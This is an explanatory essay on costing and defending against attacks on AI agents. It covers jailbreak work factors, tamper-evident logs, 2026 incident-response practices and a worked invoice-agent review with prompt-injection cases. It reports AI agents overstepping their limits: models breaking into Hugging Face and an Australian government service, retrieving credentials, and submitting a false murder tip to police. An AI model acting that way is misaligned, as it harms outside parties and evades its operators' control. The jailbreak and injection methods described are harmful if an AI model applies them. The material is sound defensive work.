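A password of four letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. An attacker who types one every five seconds needs about 26 days without a break to try them all. The 1975 tutorial suggested that industrial spies might have a computer that tests a million per second, which would try them all in less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on how fast the attacker can test guesses.

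Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that a designer could often calculate the cost of an attack this way, because an intruder can look for a programming error instead, and nobody could say how long that would take.

This doubt applies less to learned safeguards. A guard model makes mistakes at a rate testers can measure, so a designer can at least begin to calculate how much effort it takes to get past one.

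### From a failure rate to a cost

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Chance of success per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries | Average tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
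| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10,000 |

An attack that succeeds with probability *p* on each try takes 1/*p* tries on average, so if each try costs *c*, the expected cost is *c*/*p*. With a 1 percent success rate and ten cents per try, that is $10. To raise the expected cost to match a prize of $10,000, the developer would have to reduce *p* to 1 in 100,000.

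It is often easier to make each try more expensive. Suppose the provider closes an account after five refused attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, each account gives the attacker a 4.9 percent chance, so he needs about 20 accounts on average to succeed. That barely hinders him if an account costs a dollar, but it is a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified identity.

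Confirming a very low failure rate also takes many tests. If *n* independent tests produce no successful attack, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*, because at that rate there is still about a 5 percent chance that no attack would succeed in *n* tests. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 tests with no successful attack, and ruling out one above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

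### Why one discovery can make later attacks almost free

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that earlier tries make no difference. But a measured failure rate is an average over many different inputs. If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, and 1 percent of attack texts get past it, someone who sends one text a hundred times has a 1 percent chance of success, not the 63 percent the formula gives. Someone who learns from each refusal may do much better than 63 percent.

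Once an attacker finds a text that works, he can reuse it for the price of one message, and he can also publish it. Security researchers are especially concerned about *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past a model's safeguards on most forbidden questions instead of just one. If an expert spends $4,000 worth of time finding such a method and a thousand people copy it, the discovery has cost $4 per user, and the people who copied it paid nothing. By contrast, someone who guesses Alice's password usually learns nothing about Bob's.

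Part of the 1975 doubt therefore still applies, because a developer can measure how long discovery takes in a test but can't predict when somebody will discover a method and share it. The developer can control how long the method keeps working afterwards, so the estimate should also include the time needed to detect and repair a jailbreak.

### Published figures for attacks on safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse had risen from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. At an assumed $100 an hour, seven hours of labour costs $700, which may discourage someone acting on impulse but is trivial for an organized group.

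Anthropic has published the results of several tests of its harm classifiers:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, by invitation, published 2025 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Improved classifiers, published January 2026 | About 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |

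Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes after the public demonstration. Dividing 3,700 hours by four winners gives 925 hours per success, but this probably overstates the work a skilled attacker would need, since most of the hours came from people who failed. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so its clean result is weak evidence of how a usable product would perform.

Automation can lower the cost of an attack. In February 2026, AISI researchers reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for a few hundred dollars in query fees. But the attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and the classifiers flagged a great many of them. A provider that counts flagged requests and closes suspicious accounts could interrupt such an attack before it succeeds, so keeping a record of failed attempts raises the work factor.

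### When AI systems do the trying

A person may give up after a hundred refusals, but an agent's hundredth attempt takes about as much effort as its first. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), the US National Security Agency warns that attackers are already using AI to automate every stage of an intrusion.

A 2025 experiment gives a price for one kind of attack. Researchers from Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, had agents examine 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Nobody knew of any flaws in these contracts. With OpenAI's GPT-5, each examination cost $1.22 on average, and the agents found two exploitable flaws, which they tested only in simulation. The formula gives an expected cost per flaw of

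$1.22 ÷ (2 / 2,849) ≈ $1,740.

The search cost $3,476 and the two flaws would have yielded $3,694, so it would barely have made a profit. The researchers found that the text a model had to process for each successful exploit fell by about 70 percent across four generations of Claude models. If the cost of this search had fallen by as much, the proceeds would have been more than three times the cost.

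This was a search for ordinary programming errors, the kind of work whose cost Saltzer and Schroeder thought nobody could estimate. With only two successes, the estimate is still rough. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000 per flaw, and it may not apply to other software. But designers can now run such a search on their own system before an attacker does. They should repeat it when stronger models appear, because an estimate made with older models may be far too high.

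Agents can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. A designer who estimates the cost of an attack by a lone agent may therefore overestimate the cost for a group.

### Building a log that an intruder cannot quietly rewrite

Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to compromise recording was that a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the record. A *hash-chained log* addresses the second part. It uses a *hash function*, which converts any text into a short string, here called a fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The log works like this:

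1. The monitor writes the first entry, such as the time, the requested action and its decision, and computes the entry's fingerprint.
2. It writes the second entry and computes a fingerprint of that entry together with the first fingerprint.
3. It continues in the same way, so that each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

4. At short intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to a separate computer.
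5. An auditor later recomputes the chain and compares the result with the separate copy.

Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 to hide a payment. Then `h2` and `h3` no longer match the entries. If he controls the log, he can recompute both, but he can't change the copy on the other computer, so the auditor will find the mismatch. The fourth step is therefore essential. He can still remove or change entries undetected if they were written since the last copy was sent, but if the monitor sends a copy every minute, that is at most a minute's worth of records.

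In 1998 Schneier and John Kelsey described an additional protection. The logging machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. An intruder who seizes the machine gets only the current key, so he can forge later entries but can't recover the keys that protect earlier ones.

The chain reveals that an entry was deleted but cannot restore it, so the monitor should send the other computer complete entries as well as fingerprints. The chain also preserves false entries, so an agent that writes its own log can record a payment it never made. The monitor or the service that receives a request should write the entry instead, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete it.

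The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating what an agent says about itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. Philadelphia's police had such a log in 2026, after an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that officers found the original submission in the website's records.

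An investigator also needs enough detail to reconstruct the event. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends recording each authorization decision with the version of the policy, the relevant inputs and any human approval. A model may respond differently to similar inputs, so rerunning the task may not reproduce an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports this difficulty from a May 2026 workshop. The designer should therefore save what the agent read and did. This log will contain private emails and documents, so it needs its own access controls and a deletion date.

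### The American practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) applies mainly to organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten voluntary practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

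The agencies group the practices into five stages. The right-hand column gives examples of the steps they recommend:

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff and organizational readiness | Automated responses to defined scenarios, severity scores, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors | Logs out of the agent's reach, attacks on the monitors as a test |
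| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence<br>6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Time-stamped logs, saved model weights, withdrawn credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Replaying the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Timelines and transcripts for the victims' own investigators |

According to National Law Review, the evidence to keep includes both rejected and completed actions, along with the agent's reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Using a different family fits the evidence that related models share errors.

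The agencies also recommend *canaries*, traps that reveal when an agent has gone outside its boundaries. A designer might leave a fake password somewhere the agent should never reach and set an alarm to go off if anyone uses the password. In a footnote to their 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned a similar suggestion by Hollingsworth, to plant apparent flaws and watch for attempts to exploit them, but they considered this counterintelligence and outside their scope.

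Recording also has to work whenever the agent is running. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. This extends fail-safe defaults to the log, so an agent that nobody can monitor should stop. The stop should usually be automatic because agents can act faster than people can respond. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants raised this concern.

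NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Under this definition, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. The distinction helps when deciding whether to blame the model or an outsider, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to log, because an investigator often needs the log to find out whether an instruction was planted.

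The Mitiga executive also complains in TechRadar that the practices tell developers to monitor the model, the surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but omit the identities and access tokens a deployed agent uses. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in saying this, but the gap is real for a business that rents an agent. The business can see which account opened a file even when it can't see the agent's reasoning.

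### How long discovery took in 2026

A log doesn't help until somebody reads it. In one of AISI's evaluations, an agent attacked a public software project. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

Other discoveries took weeks:

| Event in 2026 | Date | Developer discovered its role | Affected party learned of it |
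|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters an Australian government statistics service | 18 June | mid-August, after about 8 weeks | 10 September, after 84 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | about 20 July | by 16 July, without OpenAI's help |
| Anthropic model sends the false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | 7 October, after 81 days |

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a statement in which OpenAI says it found the Australian case while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident. The model had run commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and written files. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed. The company could reconstruct these actions two months later, so the main failure was that nobody had noticed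 them at the time.

Notification then took almost another month. According to the Australian government's account in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency alerted the national cybersecurity centre five days later.

In the Philadelphia case, the model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms. The police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* confirms the dates. A spam filter had stopped the tip before it reached investigators, so the delay did little harm this time.

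These delays matter because organizations delete old logs. The Mitiga executive gives 90 days as a typical retention period. If the Australian agency had kept its logs for only 90 days, it would have had six days left before the relevant ones were deleted when OpenAI's email arrived, and one day left when the cybersecurity centre heard about it. A company that lets agents work on outside systems should therefore search its records routinely, and an organization that might receive such a notice should keep access logs for much longer than 90 days.

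Even a deliberate search for intruders can miss them. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two American infrastructure organizations that had asked for the test. At one, the testers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff flagging them. Staff at the other organization caught and isolated the first attempt. A designer can test an agent's monitoring the same way, by staging a harmless violation and timing the response.

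### When a record can replace prevention

The 1975 tutorial's best example in support of compromise recording is a military plan. If the commander knows that the enemy has seen it, he can draw up another, and the stolen copy becomes worthless. Recording can replace prevention only if somebody discovers the loss in time and the owner can reverse it.

A payment can meet both conditions. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice, the bank holds transfers to new recipients for 48 hours, and an employee compares payments with orders every morning. The employee can cancel the transfer before the money leaves. If the transfer is instant, the thief may move the money within minutes, before the daily check. For instant transfers, the designer should require approval beforehand or limit the amount to what the company can afford to lose.

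Whether a leak can be reversed depends on what was leaked. The owner of a stolen login key can replace it so that the stolen copy stops working, but this doesn't undo what the thief has already done. The Hugging Face break-in spread within hours, so replacing a key after a day may be too late. A hospital can't replace a patient's diagnosis. It can use a log to find out whom to warn after a leak, but it still has to prevent the leak in the first place.

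Copied model weights fail the second condition. The owner can't make the thief's copy stop working, and it loses value only as better models appear. Recording can still help during the copying if the company limits the rate of outgoing data, as Anthropic does. At 10 megabytes per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes about 28 hours. Staff who respond within an hour, as AISI's did, would stop the transfer before 4 percent of the file was copied. If they took 72 days, the thief could copy the model about sixty times, so the limit protects the weights only if somebody is watching the outgoing data.

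## Reviewing one agent against all the principles

Suppose a furniture maker with three factories buys from 200 suppliers and receives about 1,000 invoices a month, averaging $4,000 each. It has built an agent that reads email from the suppliers, matches each invoice to an order and pays the invoice.

The company and its figures are fictional, but the risk is real. *A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice with a hidden instruction that makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, and notes that staff cannot check every invoice when there are many. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that instructions added to an ordinary-looking bill still worked in some tests on recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7. People fall for similar tricks. Business email compromise, in which criminals use email to divert a company's payments, caused $3 billion in losses in 2025,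 according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

A reviewer starts by listing what the agent can reach and who can influence it:

- *Tools*: it reads and sends mail from the accounts mailbox, edits orders and supplier records, makes bank transfers, and keeps notes between sessions.
- *Data*: it can see every supplier's prices and bank account number, and all the department's mail.
- *Users*: two clerks supervise it, and a finance manager is responsible for it. Suppliers are not users, but they write most of what it reads, and anybody can email the mailbox.

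In the original design, the agent logs in as one of the clerks. A guard model, built on the same underlying model as the agent, judges each payment, and then a clerk approves it based on the agent's summary.

| Principle | Question to ask | What this design does | Weakness found | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Can somebody read the part that decides where money goes? | Two models decide | Nobody can inspect either | A short program checks every payment against the company's records |
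| Fail-safe defaults | What happens in a case nobody considered? | If the guard model doesn't answer, the payment proceeds | An outage removes the check | No match, no payment |
| Complete mediation | Does every route to the money pass a check? | The guard checks transfers only | The agent can change a supplier's account number unchecked | The agent can no longer edit supplier records |
| Open design | Would it hold if a thief knew the rules? | The guard's instructions list suspicious phrases | A thief who knows the list avoids them | The rules depend on records a thief cannot edit |
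| Separation of privilege | Could one lie deceive both approvers? | The clerk reads the agent's summary | The agent controls the clerk's evidence | For large payments, the manager reads the original order and invoice |
| Least privilege | What can the agent do that the job doesn't need? | It has all of a clerk's access | Planted text could make it delete orders or leak prices | It gets its own login, limited to invoices and open orders |
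| Least common mechanism | What do different suppliers' invoices share? | One session and one set of notes | One supplier's email can affect another's payment | Each invoice gets a new session without notes |
| Psychological acceptability | Can clerks make the decisions they are asked to make? | They approve about 48 payments a day | Nearly all are proper, so they stop looking | They see only exceptions, with the difference highlighted |
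| Work factor | What would a theft cost the thief? | Nobody has estimated it | An email costs nothing, and the thief can keep trying | Testers who know the rules measure the effort |
| Compromise recording | Would anyone notice in time? | The agent writes the log, and staff check it monthly | A thief has weeks to move the money | The bank holds payments for 24 hours, and a clerk checks its list every morning |

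The unchecked supplier record is the most serious weakness. A thief could pose as a supplier and write that its bank account had changed. The agent would update the record, and payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice would go to the thief.

After the review, the checking program allows a payment only if the order is open, the goods have arrived, the invoice is unpaid, and the amount matches the order. It takes the account number from the supplier record, never from an email. CaMeL's labels could enforce a more general rule about where the number comes from, but this agent doesn't need one.

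The program must check the amount as well as the recipient. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but a false "correction" in the data changes the amount. Digital signatures would not prevent this. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), on Google's protocol for payments by agents, points out that signed authorizations protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it.

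### Which failures are common?

A reviewer with limited time would like to know which rows of the table to examine first. The best available evidence is the set of eleven attacks on real products in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Its summary table and its case descriptions give slightly different counts of the principles that the attacks violated:

| Principle | Marked in the summary table | Named in the case descriptions |
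|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted part | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link (people's mistakes) | 2 | 1 |

Three cases account for the differences. The description of the ChatGPT memory attack adds least privilege. The description of an attack on the code editor Cursor adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. The description of the attack on OpenAI's Operator leaves out the human weak link.

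Both columns probably undercount the cases in which a person was the weak link. The attack on Cursor worked only if a developer had turned off approval prompts. In another case, Microsoft's Copilot hid stolen data in a link, which sent the data out only when the user clicked it. Neither case counts as a human weak link in the table or the text.

The researchers both chose and classified the cases, and ten of the eleven come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the group's earlier paper. The score of eleven out of eleven is also nearly automatic, because all the attacks used planted text and the paper counts obeying instructions from an unknown origin as a failure of information flow. The researchers did not score the attacks for economy of mechanism, fail-safe defaults, open design, separation of privilege or least common mechanism, so the paper cannot show that failures of these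 principles are rare.

The cases support starting a review with information flow and permissions. For the invoice agent, that means tracing how text in an email could change an account number, an amount or a recipient. Doing so would have led the reviewer to the supplier record almost immediately.

### When is another check worth its cost?

The principles sometimes require conflicting changes. Saltzer wrote in 1973 that they "help provide insight into the tradeoffs among different possible designs", which leaves the designer to make the tradeoff. For this agent, many of the conflicts are about whether an extra check is worth adding.

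Suppose a payment of amount *L* has probability *p* of being wrong. A check costs *k* and catches a share *c* of wrong payments, and the company cannot recover a share *u* of the money it loses. The check saves *p* · *c* · *u* · *L* on average, so it is worth making when

*L* > *k* / (*p* · *c* · *u*).

There is some evidence for the value of *u*. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes an FBI team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers within the United States. In 2025 the team handled 3,574 incidents with losses of $833 million and had $507 million, or 61 percent, frozen, which suggests that *u* is about 0.39. It is probably higher for a typical victim, because the team takes only cases that meet its criteria and victims may not get all the frozen money back.

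The other values are guesses that the company should replace with its own. If a manager's check costs $10 in time, catches 60 percent of wrong payments, and one large payment in 500 is wrong, it is worth making above

$10 / (0.002 × 0.6 × 0.39) ≈ $21,000.

For an invoice with a new bank account number, the chance of fraud might be one in 20. The threshold then falls to about $850, so the company should check nearly all such invoices.

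The number of cases does not appear in the formula, because a hundred similar payments multiply both the cost and the saving by a hundred. But the number of cases does affect *c* through approval fatigue. It can also be worth writing a rule for a common case. For losses that could ruin the company, the formula is only a starting point, because they deserve more protection than the average suggests.

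### More checks, more prompts

Complete mediation requires a check on all 1,000 payments. If people did the checking at a minute each, they would spend almost 17 hours a month on it. The program can check every payment instead and send only some of them to a clerk:

| Case | Times a month | Likely loss if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 925 | Usually small | Often, during the 24-hour hold | Pay |
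| Amount is up to $20 too high | 50 | $20 | Yes, by a credit on the next invoice | Pay and keep a running total |
| Amount is further off | 15 | Hundreds of dollars | Usually, if the supplier is honest | Ask a clerk |
| New bank account | 10 | $20,000 or more | Often not | Telephone the supplier on a known number |

The loss in the last row is high because a changed account number affects every later invoice. The average supplier sends five invoices a month, so a thief could collect $20,000 before the supplier asks about a month's missing payments. IC3 advises victims to verify every payment change with the intended recipient before making it.

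Clerks now handle 25 cases a month, or slightly more than one per working day. The drawback is that suppliers may discover the $20 tolerance. A supplier that sent five invoices a month and added $19 to each would gain $95, so the program reports any supplier whose running total of overcharges exceeds $50.

Refusing to pay can also cost money: with a late fee of 1.5 percent, holding a $4,000 payment for a month costs $60. The company can easily afford that to avoid a theft. A delay is more serious if the supplier stops deliveries of an essential part when a payment is late, so the program should put that supplier's exceptions at the top of the clerks' list rather than pay them unchecked.

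### A second approver adds mechanism

Separation of privilege calls for a second approval of large payments, but this requires additional software to identify the approvers, store their decisions, find a deputy when the manager is on holiday, and control who can change the list of approvers. This software becomes part of the trusted part of the system, where a mistake could let one person give both approvals.

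About 15 payments a month exceed $20,000, close to the threshold calculated above. A second approval for these is worth some added mechanism because the loss would be large and the company might not get the money back. Many business bank accounts already offer two-person approval, so the company can use that feature instead of writing its own. The manager then sees the account number and amount on the bank's screen, which the agent does not control.

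A second guard model would be easier to install but worse, because nobody can inspect it and it would probably miss many of the same wrong payments as the first.

For the other 985 payments, the company relies on the checking program and the daily review. A thief who learns the $20,000 limit could split a large false invoice into several small ones, so the limit has to apply to each supplier's weekly total.

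### Separate copies or one reviewed program?

Least common mechanism suggests a separate checking program for each factory, so that a fault at one cannot affect the others, but economy of mechanism favours a single program that somebody has read carefully. If the program has 600 lines and each of the three factories adapts its own copy, a reviewer eventually has 1,800 lines to read, and a flaw repaired in one copy may survive in the other two.

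The three factories can share the code while each keeps its own supplier records, payment limits, agent sessions and other data that changes. A flaw in the code would still expose all three at once. But the bank limits each factory to $100,000 a day, so one day's loss cannot exceed $300,000, and the 24-hour hold gives staff a chance to cancel the payments. Because a loss of that size would usually be reversible, one carefully reviewed program is the better choice. The code changes only about twice a year, so the company has time to try each new version at one factory for a week.

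Starting a new session for each invoice also means that the agent has no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot detect when a supplier sends the same invoice twice. The checking program therefore keeps the list of paid invoice numbers, which no email can alter. Clerks can also write notes about a supplier's habits, such as billing for delivery separately, and the agent may read these notes but not change them.

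### Narrow permissions and useful work

After a month with the narrower permissions, the clerks ask for some of the old ones back. The same considerations give different answers:

- *Reading warehouse records.* The program holds about 200 invoices a month because goods arrived in several deliveries, and the agent cannot see which. The records contain little that would harm the company if they leaked, so the agent gets permission to read them.
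- *Answering suppliers in its own words.* Suppliers ask about 60 questions a month that the standard replies do not cover. Nobody can recall a leaked price list, but a session for one supplier need contain only that supplier's orders. The agent may write freely if the software loads nothing else and sends the reply only to the address on record.
- *Updating bank account numbers.* This would save a clerk about ten telephone calls a month. One mistake could cost more than years of calls, so the answer is no.

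The reviewer should repeat this review when the work changes. A permission that was too risky when all suppliers shared one session may be safe once each supplier has its own.

### AgentSandbox, a design built from the same principles

AgentSandbox, the framework that Zhang and colleagues built, applies least privilege, complete mediation, psychological acceptability and defence in depth. It divides the work among five parts:

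1. A *persistent agent* keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services.
2. A *data minimizer* passes on only the information that the task needs.
3. An *ephemeral agent* carries out one task and then disappears, along with any planted instructions it has read.
4. An *I/O firewall* checks messages to and from outside services against fixed formats and rules.
5. A *response filter* examines the result before it reaches the persistent agent.

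The component that learns the data-sharing policy tries different rules and keeps those that best balance completing tasks against protecting privacy. The ephemeral agent resembles the invoice agent's separate sessions, but the two designs differ mainly in what enforces the rules. The published instructions have a language model decide which tools to allow and have the ephemeral agent check its own actions. The trusted part of that design therefore includes models, whereas the invoice agent's payments depend on a program that a person can read.

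The researchers tested AgentSandbox with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The table compares it with two simpler defences. The tool filter uses a model to select the tools for each task beforehand, and the injection detector stops the agent when it flags text as possibly planted.

| Defence | Banking tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, banking | Tasks completed, no attack, average of four areas | Successful attacks, average of four areas |
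|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 49.3% | 83.8% | 44.4% |
| Tool filter | 68.8% | 15.3% | 71.2% | 8.9% |
| Injection detector | 37.5% | 0% | 36.6% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | 87.5% | 5.6% | 82.0% | 4.3% |

The paper's text gives the average attack success rate without a defence as 58.84 percent, but that is the average of a neighbouring column, which measures tasks completed under attack. The correct average is 44.35 percent, so AgentSandbox's improvement is still large but smaller than the text suggests.

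Crude restrictions can make an agent less useful. With the tool filter, the agent failed more than a fifth of the banking tasks that it completed without protection. With AgentSandbox, it failed none of those tasks in normal use, but under attack it completed 67.4 percent of banking tasks, compared with 78.5 percent for the unprotected agent.

These results may not carry over to paying invoices. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked how much she had spent in a month, and a planted note told the agent to send money. AgentSandbox refused to send it because answering a question about spending does not require the payment tool. The invoice agent always needs that tool, so its protection has to come from rules about the recipient and the amount.

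The test also used only one fixed attack, a message that claimed to come from the user and asked for another task first, so a designer can learn little from it about attackers who adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite planted text, with feedback only on whether each version had worked. Five defences had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks against GPT-4o-mini. The rewritten attacks got past all but Progent, which checks each tool call against explicit rules. Success against one detector rose from zero to 28 percent.

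Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, also found that Progent remained effective. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. They used a small model and one hand-written attack template, and caution that a stronger attack might succeed more often. Neither group tested AgentSandbox, but the results favour explicit rules like those the invoice agent now uses.

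Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to act on whatever it read without specifying the action. The clerks should therefore ask the agent to "match these invoices to open orders", and never to "deal with whatever is in the mailbox".
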